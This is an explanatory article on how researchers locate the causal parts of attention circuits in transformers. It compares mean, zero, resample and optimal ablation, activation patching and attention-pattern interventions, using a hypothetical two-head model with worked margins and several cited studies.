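# Mean ablation, all-attention controls and first-layer value swaps: locating the causal parts of an attention circuit in a small transformer

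## What is an attention circuit, and what does it mean to locate its causal parts?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and computes a score, the logit, for every token that might come next. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a trained network's outputs by examining its internal parts. In transformers, much of that work concerns attention heads, which carry information from one position in the sequence to another. An attention circuit is a set of these heads, and the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour, such as copying a word from earlier in the text.

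Locating the causal parts of a circuit means finding out which heads and input positions the behaviour depends on. Researchers do this by changing something inside the model and measuring how the output changes. They may replace a head's output with its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or replace the value a head reads at one position with the value a different token would have supplied there (a value swap). These experiments take little work to run, but it is easy to read too much into the results, even in a model small enough to work through by hand.

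### How a head moves information

A transformer keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the sequence. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position (a learned vector representing the token) plus an embedding of the position itself. Every later component reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of these embeddings and all the outputs added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own. Information in the stream stays there unless a later component removes it, so a head in the second layer can still read a token's original embedding.

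An attention head at position *i* may read position *i* itself and all earlier positions. From the stream $x_i$ it computes a query, $q_i = x_i W_Q$. From the stream at each position *j* that it may read it computes a key, $k_j = x_j W_K$, and a value vector, $v_j = x_j W_V$. The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are fixed once training ends. The dot product of query and key, divided by a constant, gives a score for each position, and a function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The weights $A_{ij}$ are the head's attention pattern at position *i*. The head averages the value vectors with these weights and projects the result back into the residual stream through an output matrix $W_O$:

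$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

If a layer has several heads, their outputs are added together. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) starts from the same formula and writes a whole attention layer as one sum over heads and positions.

In this formula, queries and keys determine the attention weights, and so where the head takes its information from, while values and the output matrix determine what information it passes on. Elhage and colleagues illustrate this separation with a thought experiment in which a one-layer, attention-only transformer is run once to save its attention patterns, then run again with those patterns held fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. A value swap relies on the same separation, since it changes a value vector without changing the attention weights.

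Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform the vector at one position without reference to any other. Normalisation, which rescales the vector, also acts on each position separately. Attention is therefore the only operation that moves information between positions (*Sightline*, 2026; *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers*, 2025). Hybrid models are an exception, because they replace some attention layers with state-space layers that also move information across positions. Elhage and colleagues illustrate the role of attention with a transformer that has no layers. It converts each token's embedding straight into logits, so it can at best learn which token tends to follow which. If the output at the last position depends on an earlier token, some attention head must have brought the information there.

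### A small model to compute by hand

The following model is hypothetical, and its numbers are made up for illustration. The input has five tokens. The first four are memory cells, each holding A or B. The fifth is a pointer to one of the cells, and the model must output what that cell holds. Given the cells A B B A and a pointer to cell 3, the correct output is B.

The model has two attention layers with one head each, no MLPs and no normalisation. Head H0 is in layer 0, whose inputs are only the token and position embeddings, and head H1 is in layer 1. At the pointer's position, each head puts all its weight on the named cell, so $A_{5j}$ is 1 for that cell and 0 everywhere else. A real softmax only comes close to this. A single token names the cell, so the query computed from it contains the whole address, and even a head in layer 0 can attend to the right cell. Each head adds +3 to the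 difference logit(A) − logit(B) if the cell holds A, and −3 if it holds B. The pointer's own embedding adds nothing to the difference.

| Cells and pointer | Named cell holds | H0 adds | H1 adds | logit(A) − logit(B) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A B B A, cell 3 | B | −3 | −3 | −6 | 6 |
| A B **A** A, cell 3 | A | +3 | +3 | +6 | 6 |
| **B** B B A, cell 3 | B | −3 | −3 | −6 | 6 |
| A B B A, cell 4 | A | +3 | +3 | +6 | 6 |

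H1 reads the cell's original embedding, and H0 adds to the stream only in dimensions that H1 does not read, so the two heads are separate routes from the cell to the output. Heads in trained models are often less separate. A second-layer head may read what a first-layer head has written, either to pass it on as a value or to guide where it attends, which Elhage and colleagues call composition. The illustration assumes that this does not happen.

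### Margin and circuit

The last column of the table gives the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the wrong one. A positive margin always means that the model is right, whereas the meaning of a positive logit(A) − logit(B) depends on which answer is correct. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) argues for this measure on the grounds that the residual stream is additive. Each component adds something to the stream and so, up to normalisation, adds an amount to the logit difference. Probabilities are not additive in this way. If A and B are the only possible outputs, a margin of 6 corresponds to a probability of 99.8% for the right answer, a margin of 3 to 95.3% and a margin of 0 to 50%. Suppose two heads each contribute 3 points to a margin of 6. Removing one lowers the probability by less than 5 percentage points, and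 then removing the other lowers it by about 45. A researcher who looked only at probability would credit nearly all of the effect to whichever head was removed last, even though the two contribute equally. Accuracy is coarser still, since it does not change until the margin reaches zero.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also recommend the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the difference can rise either because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's logit fell, so an intervention that merely damages a confidently wrong model will look like an improvement. They advise checking the individual logits as well.

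*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) treats a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. An edge connects two components when the output of one can contribute to the input of the other. A circuit is a sparse part of this graph that is responsible for a given behaviour. In the illustration, the circuit consists of heads H0 and H1, with edges from the embeddings to each head and from each head to the logits, and no edge between the heads.

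However, H0 alone would also give the right answer on every input, with a margin of 3, and so would H1 alone. Which set counts as the circuit depends on whether it must reproduce only the right answer or the full margin. The same difficulty arises in trained models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, varying only how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits differed in structure, even when extraction was repeated under identical conditions, but the tests found no reliable evidence that they computed different things. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. It is therefore safest to read a published circuit as one of possibly many sets of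 components that can perform the task. Heimersheim and Nanda add that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest such set.

### Necessary, sufficient, or carrying the information

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if that component alone can preserve or restore the behaviour. To test necessity, a researcher disrupts the component in an otherwise intact run of the model. To test sufficiency, the researcher either removes everything else or restores only that component in a run where the behaviour is absent. The usual way to restore a component is activation patching, which saves an internal vector from a run on one input and inserts it at the same place in a run on another.

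Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to show that a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If a behaviour requires both component X and component Y, breaking either one destroys the behaviour, and restoring only one in a broken run doesn't bring it back. If either X or Y is enough, breaking one has no effect, and restoring one brings the behaviour back. H0 and H1 resemble the second case when the criterion is a correct answer, because setting H0's contribution to zero leaves a margin of 3 and the output is still correct. When the criterion is a margin of 6, both heads are necessary and neither is sufficient. Researchers therefore need to specify the measure they are using when they call a component necessary or sufficient.

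*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives the same split between patching and removal mathematically. In its idealised model, several components each hold enough information to flip a decision when patched in, but none of them is individually necessary for that decision. The proof concerns a simplified single block and the tests are synthetic, so it remains open how often patching and removal disagree in trained language models.

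Saying that a component carries some piece of information is a more specific claim. It means that the component's output varies with that information and that the variation reaches the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Its activations reflect many facts, including that the sentence is in English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Removing a component that registers only the language might well ruin the answer, which would make the component necessary. But replacing its output with the one it produces on "The Louvre is in" would change nothing, because both sentences are in English, so the component carries nothing about the landmark. In the small model, both heads carry the content of the named cell but not of the other three.

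The choice of the two inputs thus determines which information a patching experiment traces. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, pairs a prompt about the Colosseum with one about the Eiffel Tower. If a patch from the Eiffel Tower run shifts the answer towards "Paris", the patched activation was enough to produce that answer in the new context. If the answer does not change, *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was elsewhere. That conclusion can be wrong when a behaviour needs two components together, as in an AND gate, because one of them may carry the landmark and still change nothing when patched alone.

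Patching can also separate the parts of a single head. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports on an early attention layer that passes information forward from a word's first token. In that layer, almost all of the difference between the two inputs came through the value vectors at one position, which carry the information the heads copy. Patching the queries, keys or attention patterns, which determine where the heads attend, had a negligible effect.

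None of these properties shows that a component is specific to one task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, then tested each task after removing its own circuit and, separately, the circuits of the other tasks. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP blocks, removing the task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the others with one extraction method, and by 5.4 points more with another. Most of those circuits were causally important, but they consisted largely of the same components.

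### What the attention weights leave out

The easiest way to look for a circuit is to plot the attention pattern and see where the weight goes. This would work perfectly in the small model, where both heads put all their weight on the named cell, but an attention map is still only an observation. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, rank evidence by what it can support, following computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. An observation shows that two things vary together; an intervention shows that changing one changes the other; a counterfactual claim concerns what would have happened on one particular input. For example, if activations in some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but the layer doesn't necessarily produce the refusal. Even a successful intervention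 shows only that a change at this place changes the output under the conditions tested.

A trained model similar to the illustration shows how far the attention weights and the behaviour can diverge. Alex Towell describes the task in *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference*, part of a teaching series on neural networks. The input is a string of memory bits followed by an address, and the model must output the bit at that address. Here the address occupies several tokens, so a first-layer query at the final position does not yet contain the whole address. One layer has to gather the address bits before another can fetch the memory bit. With a small memory, the attention maps showed this pattern, and the relevant head at the output position put almost all its weight on the addressed cell. As Towell enlarged the memory, the two-layer model stopped solving the task. Making it wider or training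 it longer did not help, but adding a third layer did.

In June 2026 Towell's follow-up, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, tested the deeper model by flipping individual bits. Flipping the bit in the addressed cell changed the output to match about 99.5% of the time, while flipping any other bit changed the output about 0.5% of the time. In the small model the corresponding figures would be 100% and 0%, as the first three rows of the table illustrate. Towell calls the result airtight. It is very strong evidence about which input the output depends on, though the remaining 0.5% makes it a slight overstatement to say that the output depends on "nothing else". The attention maps had become nearly useless, because for most addresses the attention from the final position barely concentrated on the right cell.

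This can happen because position *j* contributes $A_{ij} v_j W_O$ to a head's output, and the attention weight $A_{ij}$ is only one factor in that product. Suppose the small model's input also had a start token, and H0 gave 0.9 of its weight to that token and 0.1 to the named cell. If the start token's projected value added nothing to the logit difference and the cell's added +30 or −30 before weighting, H0 would still contribute exactly +3 or −3, even though its attention map would show most of the weight on the start token.

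Large models show a similar pattern. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found heads in the open language model Llama-3.1-8B that give much of their attention to the first token, although it contributes very little to the layer's output. They measure a position's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the relative length of its projected value vector, and how closely that vector aligns with the output. To compare this measure with others, they deleted the values of tokens that each measure ranked high or low and recorded how much worse the model predicted text. Across four models of seven to eight billion parameters, raw attention weights were the poorest guide to which tokens mattered. The main comparison excluded positions that resemble the first token, so they cannot explain this result.

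Attention maps can also mislead when a computation is spread over several heads and layers, as Towell reports it was in the larger-memory model. In a patching experiment, Towell took a run with the addressed bit flipped, replaced the residual stream with that from the unflipped run, one layer and position at a time, and noted where this restored the original answer. These locations formed a path that the attention maps had not shown, running across the layers from the addressed cell towards the output position.

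To apply the same procedure to the small model, let the original input be A B A A with a pointer to cell 3, which gives a difference of +6, and let the flipped input be A B B A, which gives −6. Restoring the stream at cell 3 before layer 0 returns the difference to +6, as does restoring it at the pointer's position after layer 1. Between the two layers, either patch alone moves the difference only to 0. With the patch at the cell, H1 reads A and adds +3, but H0 has already added −3. With the patch at the pointer's position, H0's +3 is restored, but H1 still reads B and adds −3.

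Towell first supposed that a particular layer of the trained model refines a lookup begun by earlier layers, and then that the heads divide the addresses among themselves. Testing refuted both of these neater accounts. The percentages come from one small model built for teaching, and the post does not give its memory size, so they do not estimate how language models behave in general. The gap between weight and contribution, however, follows from the formula and applies to any transformer. Patching the residual stream can identify a layer and a position but not the head that put the information there, because the stream at a given layer already contains the summed output of every earlier head. To identify the head, a researcher has to intervene on the heads themselves.

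## What exactly does mean ablation replace, and with what?

Mean ablation replaces what a head adds to the residual stream with the average of what it adds over a chosen set of inputs. Later components still receive a vector from the head, but that vector no longer depends on the current input. Researchers also call this a knockout, a word that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use more broadly for running a model without a given head. The procedure has five steps:

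1. Choose a set of reference inputs.
2. Run the model on each of them and save the head's output at every position.
3. Average the saved vectors.
4. Run the model on a test input. When the computation reaches the head, discard its output, insert the average, and let everything after that point run as usual.
5. Measure the margin and compare it with the intact model's margin on the same input.

In the small model, the reference set can include every possible input. There are 16 ways to fill the four cells, each with four possible pointers, which makes 64 inputs. The named cell holds A in half of them and B in the other half, so H0's contributions of +3 and −3 average to 0. Replacing H0's output with this average leaves only H1's contribution, so the margin falls from 6 to 3 on every input.

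Trained models have far too many possible inputs to average over them all, so researchers average over a sample, which introduces sampling error. For a contribution that is equally likely to be +3 or −3, the standard error over *n* random inputs is $3/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.3 for 100 inputs and about 0.95 for ten. A small reference set should also exclude the test input. If the test input is one of *n* reference inputs, 1/*n* of its own output remains in the replacement.

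### The mean and the deviation

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, a study of attention heads in models trained to reason, split a head's output at each position into two parts. In the notation used above for head outputs,

$$h_i(x) = \mu_i + \delta_i(x)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the head's average output at position *i* and $\delta_i(x)$ is the amount by which its output on input *x* differs from that average. Zero ablation, which replaces the output with the zero vector, removes both parts. Mean ablation removes only the deviation.

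H0's average contribution is zero, so the two methods agree in the original small model. Suppose H0 also adds a constant +2 to logit(A) − logit(B), whatever the cells hold. It then contributes +5 when the named cell holds A and −1 when it holds B. The constant is a static prior, a part of the output that does not depend on the relevant input.

| Treatment of H0 | Margin when the answer is A | Margin when the answer is B |
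|---|---|---|
| Intact | 8 | 4 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 1 |
| Zero ablation | 3 | 3 |

Mean ablation lowers the margin by 3 points on every input, which is the amount H0's information about the cell contributes. Zero ablation lowers it by 5 points when the answer is A and by 1 when the answer is B, because it also removes the constant push towards A. On a balanced set of inputs, both methods reduce the average margin from 6 to 3, so the average alone doesn't distinguish them.

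The two methods' results can differ much more if a later component depends on the constant. Suppose the original H0 also writes a constant in a dimension that H1's query reads. H1 attends to the named cell when the constant is present, and spreads its attention evenly over the four cells when it is absent. Mean ablation of H0 keeps the constant, so H1 still works and the margin is 3. Zero ablation removes it, so on A B B A, H1 averages two As and two Bs and contributes nothing, which leaves a margin of 0. This failure shows that the model needs H0, but not that all the information about the cell travelled through H0.

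The right method therefore depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to delete a head to shrink a model needs to know what happens when its whole output disappears. Mean ablation is better for finding out which head carries information about the input, provided that the average makes sense.

Park and colleagues chose zero ablation because they could not construct a good average. Their mathematics problems varied in length and content, so the fiftieth token of one solution had little in common with the fiftieth token of another. In a pilot on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, they mean-ablated five heads from its reasoning circuit and, separately, five heads from the base model's circuit. Both interventions reduced the score on competition problems from about 60 to about 50. They then adopted zero ablation as an "intentionally aggressive" test, and they appropriately interpret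 a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads under complete removal. But the two groups of heads may matter about equally, as the pilot suggested. Choosing a method because it separates the groups risks assuming the difference that the experiment is supposed to test.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, define a total ablation as one whose replacement value is statistically independent of the input. Zero ablation and mean ablation over all the task's inputs both qualify. So does resample ablation, which inserts the component's output on another, randomly drawn input.

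They then distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. It can delete information the model was using, or it can "spoof" later components by inserting misleading information. For example, the small model might run on an input whose named cell holds B, with H0's output replaced by its output on an input whose named cell holds A. The replacement deletes H0's information about the cell and inserts false information that contradicts H1. In a trained model, such a contradiction can also produce later activations that never occurred during training. A measure of importance should ideally count only the deletion.

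The mean-and-deviation split shows how the methods differ:

| Method | What replaces the output | Change to the residual stream | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | The zero vector | $-\mu - \delta(x)$ | Later components treat zero as neutral |
| Mean | $\mu$ | $-\delta(x)$ | Later components treat the average as neutral |
| Resample | The output on a random input *x*′ | $-\delta(x) + \delta(x')$ | A realistic value does little harm even when it contradicts the input |
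| Optimal | A constant $a^*$ that minimises the loss | $-\delta(x) + (a^* - \mu)$ | The relevant comparison is the best the rest of the model could do |

Averaged over many draws of *x*′, resample ablation produces the same change as mean ablation, so the two methods give the same average margin in the small model. Resampling H0 leaves a margin of 6 half the time and 0 the other half, which averages 3. But the average probability of the right answer is about 75% under resampling and 95.3% under mean ablation. If we measure probability, H0 therefore looks far more important under resampling, even though the average margin is the same.

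Resampling also adds noise, because each result depends on the donor, the input that supplied the replacement. One group of researchers studied a two-layer, attention-only model with eight heads per layer. They resampled the outputs of two heads that copy repeated text, which raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 on tokens selected as places where copying often helps. To keep donor choice from affecting comparisons, they paired each text with a single donor and kept the pairs for all later experiments, so a change of donor could not explain a difference between two experiments.

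Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson propose, replaces the output with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's output, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that measures how far apart they are. No total ablation can give a lower expected loss. The proof is short. If the replacement is independent of the input, its expected loss is an average of the losses that the individual values of *a* would give, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. There is no formula for $a^*$ in a real network, so they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

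The mean is not always close to the optimum. If three-quarters of the inputs to the original small model have A in the named cell, H0's mean contribution becomes +1.5. Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The four replacements for H0 compare as follows.

| Replacement | H0's contribution | Margin, answer A | Margin, answer B | Average loss |
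|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | +0.58 | 3.58 | 2.42 | 0.042 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.049 |
| Mean | +1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.059 |
| Resample | +3 or −3 | 6 or 0 | 6 or 0 | 0.261 |

A slight push towards A helps, because A is the more common answer, but the push from the mean is too large. Zero ablation therefore does less damage than mean ablation here, even though H0's information is unchanged.

Li and Janson tested the methods on a standard task for the language model GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a store and that Mary gave an apple to someone, and it must complete the sentence with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, optimal ablation raised the loss 11.1% as much as zero ablation did, 17.7% as much as resampling did and 33.0% as much as mean ablation did. Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss under the other methods to spoofing, because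 the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other replacements do. If they are right, then for half of the components, at least two-thirds of the rise in loss under mean ablation was a side effect of the inserted value.

They also ranked the components by importance under each method and compared each ranking with one from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement from a near copy of the prompt, here with the names changed at random. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Mean ablation is therefore a reasonable way to order components on this task, even though it overstates how much each one matters.

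Optimal ablation has its own weakness, because its constant is fitted to the task and can exploit regularities such as the excess of A answers above. A small effect means that the rest of the model could perform the task about as well with a well-chosen constant in place of the component's output, but the intact model may still use the component's information. Li and Janson also acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because every possible value may convey something to later layers.

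### When the model never produces the average

H0 contributes only +3 or −3, so it never outputs its balanced average of 0. The same thing happens in higher dimensions. Suppose a head writes the address of the named cell as a point on a circle, with cells 1 to 4 at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If all four cells are equally common, the mean is the centre, (0, 0), which corresponds to no cell.

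Whether this matters depends on how later components use the vector. One might take the vector's dot product with each of the four points. For a real address, this gives 1 for the correct cell, −1 for the opposite one and 0 for the other two. At the centre, all four dot products are 0, which softmax turns into equal weights of 25%, so in this case the centre represents missing information well.

A component that first rescales the vector to length 1 behaves differently. The exact centre has no direction, but a sample average of (0.02, 0.01) becomes about (0.89, 0.45), which looks like a definite address between cells 1 and 2. Normalisation layers rescale the whole residual stream, so the risk of creating such a false address is greatest where the ablated head supplies much of the stream's length.

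*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) reports uneven distributions of this kind in trained models, in individual channels of the heads' weighted averages before the output projection. Most channels had values spread roughly symmetrically around zero, which helps explain why zero and mean ablation often give similar results. A minority did not, including one in the language model RoBERTa whose values formed two peaks, neither at zero. The mean of such a channel can fall between the peaks, where values are rare.

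Their alternative, peak ablation, sorts a channel's values into bins and replaces them with the midpoint of the fullest bin. They compared the methods by ablating randomly chosen channels in four models. With half the channels ablated in Mistral 7B, accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Peak ablation did best in more cases than any other method, but its advantage was small. With 90% of RoBERTa's channels ablated, accuracy was lower with peak ablation (6.4%) than with mean ablation (10.5%) or zero ablation (11.2%). In a vision transformer, the differences between the three methods were not statistically significant.

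Choosing a typical value for each channel can also produce an atypical vector. On the circle above, each coordinate is 0 for two of the four cells, so 0 is its most common value. Peak ablation would therefore insert (0, 0), the same point as the mean.

Resampling avoids the problem in one sense, because it inserts only vectors that the head actually produced, but it would insert the wrong address three times out of four. In Mistral, resampling reduced accuracy to between 17.9% and 27.0%. Pochinkov and colleagues took their replacement values from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so these figures probably overstate how much resampling from ordinary text would reduce accuracy.

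Averaged attention patterns can be just as untypical. In the two-layer model described earlier, some layer-0 heads attend almost entirely to copies of the current token. Because these copies occur in different places in different texts, the pattern averaged over many texts puts most of its weight on the current position and a little on the first token, and spreads the rest thinly across the sequence. The heads attend quite differently on a text with several copies of the current token.

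### Which inputs go into the average

Mean ablation removes the differences between the reference inputs and keeps whatever they have in common. The choice of reference inputs can therefore change the result completely, as it does for H0 in the original small model:

| Reference inputs | H0's mean contribution | Margin after mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 inputs | 0 | 3 |
| Inputs with the same pointer as the test input | 0 | 3 |
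| Only inputs whose answer is A | +3 | 6 when the answer is A, 0 when it is B |
| Inputs with the same answer as the test input | +3 or −3 | 6 |

In the last row, the group average leaks the information that the ablation was supposed to remove. Every input with the answer A produces the same contribution from H0, so the average for that group is exactly H0's original output. The margin therefore stays at 6, and H0 appears to do nothing. By Li and Janson's definition this is only a partial ablation, because the replacement depends on the test input.

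Researchers can easily leak the correct answer by accident through their choice of average. Someone studying how a model classifies film reviews might compute separate averages for positive and negative reviews, perhaps because the data came in two files. Using a separate average for each sentence template can also leak the answer if some templates usually go with one answer. Researchers can check for a leak by asking whether anyone could guess the correct answer just from knowing which average was used.

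An experimenter can also condition on part of the input deliberately. If a head carried both the address and the contents of the cell, averaging over inputs with the same pointer would keep the address and remove the contents. Counterfactual ablation is similar, because it takes the replacement from a near copy that keeps most of the original prompt. The replacement then fits the rest of the model's activations better, which reduces spoofing, but Li and Janson point out that it may also contain information useful for the task.

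A reference set that differs from the test set creates the opposite problem. If $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean over the reference inputs and $\mu$ the mean over the test inputs, the change to the stream is

$$-\delta(x) + (\mu_{\text{ref}} - \mu)$$

The term in brackets is a shift unrelated to removing information. Suppose the reference inputs have A in the named cell three-quarters of the time and the test inputs are balanced. The shift is then +1.5, and the margins after ablation are 4.5 for A and 1.5 for B. A reader might conclude that H0 matters more for inputs whose answer is B, although it contributes equally to both. Park and colleagues recommend matching the reference inputs to the test inputs in token position and prompt structure, which keeps this shift small.

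### A disagreement in Gemma-2-2B

An experiment on Gemma-2-2B, an open language model from Google, shows how much the choice of replacement can matter. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at layer 12. The autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, here 100 out of 16,384. The researcher wanted to trace one feature to one attention head.

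The researcher used 2,000 synthetic sequences, each with a random prefix, two tokens A B, a short gap and then A again. The model was supposed to predict B, and did so about 58% of the time with the autoencoder in place. Feature 15289 responded most strongly to these sequences relative to matched controls. In ordinary text, it was most active on the second occurrence of a recently repeated word or phrase. The researcher then mean-ablated the layer-12 heads one at a time, using means from the same kind of synthetic sequence, and recorded how the feature's activation changed.

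| Head in layer 12 | Change in feature 15289, zero ablation | Change in feature 15289, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Under zero ablation, head 3 (L12H3) looked like the source of the feature, and the researcher had begun to write it up as a one-head circuit. Under mean ablation, removing the same head slightly increased the feature's activation, and ablating any single head changed it by at most about 14%. Both methods gave similar results for a second feature, which responded to parallel phrasing. Its activation fell by about 30% when the researcher ablated head 6.

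The researcher's explanation is that later computation responds unpredictably to an output of exactly zero because a head never produces one during training. That may be right, but the split into mean and deviation suggests a simpler explanation, which is that head 3's average output may support the feature while the variation around that average does not.

This possibility is hard to dismiss because every synthetic sequence in the reference set contains a repeated token, and the feature responds to repeated tokens. If head 3 signals that a token has occurred before, it may do so on all the sequences, in which case the signal would be part of the mean and mean ablation would leave it in place. The experiment therefore casts doubt on the claim that differences in head 3's output between these sequences drive the feature, but it does not rule out that head 3 helps to activate the feature. Averaging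 over sequences without repeated tokens would help to show whether it does.

The researcher acknowledged that the result covers only one model, one layer and one dictionary size. The qualitative finding held when the researcher retrained the autoencoder from two more random starting points, but the effect sizes come from a single run. The researcher did not try resample ablation or test the circuit on natural text. The small effects under mean ablation could mean that many heads each contribute a little, or that several heads can each do the job alone. The researcher leaned towards the first explanation, with about 60% confidence. The researcher also advised repeating any zero ablation result with mean ablation before believing it, which is sensible as long as null results under mean ablation get the same scrutiny.

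### Positions

A researcher can compute a separate average for each position or a single average over all of them. If the version of H0 that adds a constant +2 at the pointer's position adds nothing at the four cells, its average at the pointer's position is +2, but its average over all five positions is only +0.4. Inserting +0.4 gives margins of 3.4 for A and 2.6 for B, closer to those from zero ablation (3 and 3) than to those from mean ablation with separate averages (5 and 1). The single average also adds 0.4 at each cell, where H0 added nothing.

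Averaging each position separately avoids this distortion, but it only makes sense if a position plays the same role in every reference input. This holds for the small model and for prompts built from a fixed template, but rarely for ordinary text, as Park and colleagues found with their mathematics problems.

The researcher must also decide where to insert the replacement. In the small model, only the pointer's position matters, but other circuits do essential work earlier in the sequence. Olsson and colleagues describe a circuit that completes A B … A with B. One head writes information about the preceding token at each position, so B's position holds a record that A came before it. A later head, called an induction head, uses this record to find B when A appears again, and copies B.

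Ablating the first head only at the final A leaves the record at B intact, and the model still predicts B. Ablating the head at every position removes the record and breaks the circuit. A null result at the final position therefore doesn't show that a head is irrelevant. If ablating every position has an effect, it's still unclear which position produced it.

### Head outputs and attention patterns

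Papers also use "mean ablation" for different operations. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, a study of how models cope with damaged inputs, Garg and Beck (2026) "mean-ablate" a head by replacing its attention pattern with equal weights on every position it may read. The value vectors, and therefore the head's output, still come from the current input.

Suppose the small model receives A B A A with a pointer to cell 2, which holds B. H0 normally contributes −3. If H0 instead puts a weight of one-fifth on each of the five positions, it contributes (3 − 3 + 3 + 3)/5, or +1.2. The sum has only four terms because the pointer's value is zero. H1 still contributes −3, so the margin is 1.8. Replacing H0's output with its average over all 64 inputs would give a margin of 3.

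If cell 4 changes from A to B, the flattened head contributes 0 instead of +1.2 and the margin rises to 3, even though the pointer still points to cell 2. The head can no longer select a cell, but it still passes on information about what the cells contain. A model that remains accurate with flattened attention may therefore still be moving useful information between positions. A related method, which averages a head's attention pattern over reference inputs and applies the result to the current value vectors, has the same limitation.

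### Frozen or free attention in later layers

Replacing an early head's output changes the residual stream from which later heads compute their queries and keys, so their attention patterns may shift. The usual procedure allows this. The alternative, pattern-preserving ablation, replaces the early head's output but keeps every attention pattern as it was in the intact run, as in Elhage and colleagues' thought experiment.

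In the version of the small model where H1's attention depends on a constant from H0, zero-ablating H0 on A B B A with a pointer to cell 3 reduces the margin to 0 if H1's attention can change. If the attention patterns are frozen, H1 still reads the named cell and the margin is 3. The difference between the two margins measures H0's effect on where H1 attends.

Freezing the attention patterns makes it easier to isolate the content a head supplies, but it can hide heads that direct other heads' attention. In the circuit for A B … A, the induction head needs the first head's output to attend to B. With frozen patterns, it still attends to B after the first head is ablated, so the first head looks unnecessary. Comparing the frozen run with one that recomputes the patterns avoids this mistake.

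### Replacing the output at the right point in the code

Researchers usually carry out an ablation with a hook, a piece of code that intercepts a vector at a chosen point in the computation and changes it. The correct place for the hook follows from how most software computes attention. It doesn't calculate each head's output separately. Instead, it joins the heads' weighted averages $z_1, \dots, z_H$ end to end and multiplies the result by one large output matrix:

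$$[z_1, z_2, \dots, z_H]\,W_O = \sum_{k=1}^{H} z_k W_O^{(k)}$$

Here $W_O^{(k)}$ is the block of rows that belongs to head *k*. Each head has its own block of channels before the multiplication, but afterwards each channel contains a sum of contributions from all the heads. In many models the two vectors have the same width, so code that selects "the channels of head 3" runs without an error in either place. Ablating those channels before the multiplication removes head 3. Ablating them afterwards removes a slice of every head's output and leaves most of head 3's output untouched.

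For example, let two heads with one channel each have weighted averages of 3 and 1, and let the output matrix turn $(z_1, z_2)$ into $(z_1 + z_2,\; z_1 - z_2)$. The intact output is (4, 2). Setting the first head to zero before the multiplication gives (1, −1), which is the second head's contribution. Setting the first channel to zero after the multiplication gives (0, 2), which still contains part of both heads. Zeroing channels after the multiplication can therefore make an unimportant head look important, because the channels attributed to it also contain other heads' contributions. It can also hide the effect of a head that matters.

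The error affects mean ablation as much as zero ablation. Because the multiplication is linear, the mean can be taken before or after it, as long as the heads' contributions remain separate. The code excerpt published with the Gemma-2-2B experiment hooks the output of the attention module and selects a head there. Attention modules normally return the sum over heads, which has no separate entry for each head, so it is unclear from the excerpt alone where the replacement took place.

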